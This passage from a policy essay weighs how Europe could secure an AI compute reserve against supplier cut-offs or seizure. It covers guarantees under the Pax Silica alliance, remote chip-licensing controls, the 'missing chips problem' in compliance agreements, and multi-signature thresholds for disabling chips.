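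Reiners thinks Europeans have overestimated the danger of a deliberate cut-off. He describes the Fable 5 suspension as a hasty response to an alleged security weakness, and argues that Washington has less self-destructive ways to pressure its allies than shutting down its most profitable companies. He still wants the United States to guarantee Europe access to its AI technology, because the fear itself pushes buyers towards other suppliers.

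The EU has asked for such a guarantee. In late June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. France had lifted its objections after receiving informal assurances that members would not have to copy American chip export controls, for example on ASML's machines. The EU's most senior digital official, Roberto Viola, went to Washington to sign. According to Reiners, his main request was a promise of future access to advanced chips and models, which he did not get.

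Reiners' argument is convincing when the supplier government wants to sell chips and needs European help against China. It is much weaker when a ruler is trying to entrench their own power and may care little about lost sales. A written guarantee has the same weakness, because a ruler who ignores domestic law would probably ignore a promise to Brussels too.

Some assurances would still be useful under a hostile successor, because the supplier would have to fulfil them before relations broke down. It could deliver spare boards, give the host tested copies of the firmware and drivers, train local repair staff, or sign licences with no expiry date. The host would keep all of these afterwards. A promise of future deliveries could even make the host less safe, if it persuaded the owner not to stockpile parts.

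### The case for keeping a way to stop the chips

The controls that an entrencher could abuse also have legitimate uses, such as making smuggled chips useless. Removing every outside control from a reserve would prevent both hostile and well-meaning suppliers from shutting it down. If an armed group or a new dictator seized the self-run reserve, they could still use most of its accelerators five years later.

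Aarne and Petrie raise a related difficulty, which they call the "missing chips problem". Suppose governments agree to limit dangerous AI development and to prove that they are complying. One of them could hide some of its chips and claim to have lost them. If the others could deny licences to the missing chips, they would have less reason to suspect cheating. A large stock of chips that need no licence makes such an agreement harder to reach, even if their owner is honest.

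Better accounting partly answers the objection, because auditors can count a site's accelerators without being able to switch any of them off. Spares need more attention, because 10,000 boxed accelerators would be far easier to steal than a working cluster. Installing the spares from the start would therefore reduce the risk of theft and provide more computing power.

The host can also stop a seized reserve without anyone's licence by disconnecting the site from the grid at a substation outside the fence. The occupiers would then have only the stored diesel. A private power station with its own fuel would remove this option. If the owner has encrypted the models and keeps the keys elsewhere, the occupiers would get the machines without the models, although they could load others that are free to download.

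These responses fail if the host's own government becomes the entrencher. It would control the police, the substation and perhaps the keys. Other countries could refuse to supply it with parts and new chips, but that works slowly in the scenario, and the government could do a great deal of harm in 90 days with 100,000 accelerators. Dividing the reserve among three countries would limit the loss to a third. To do more than that, outsiders would need sanctions, sabotage or force.

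Shared control would help in this case, but it could protect criminals as well as honest owners. If one signature out of five keeps a chip running, a smuggler needs only one friendly government. Requiring three signatures would make it easier to disable stolen chips, but a government trying to entrench itself would then need only two allies to stop the reserve. The better threshold depends on whether a captured supplier or a captured reserve is the more likely danger, and nobody has good evidence about that. Giving one government sole power to refuse licences is hard to justify on either ground, since the other keyholders could also deny them to stolen chips.
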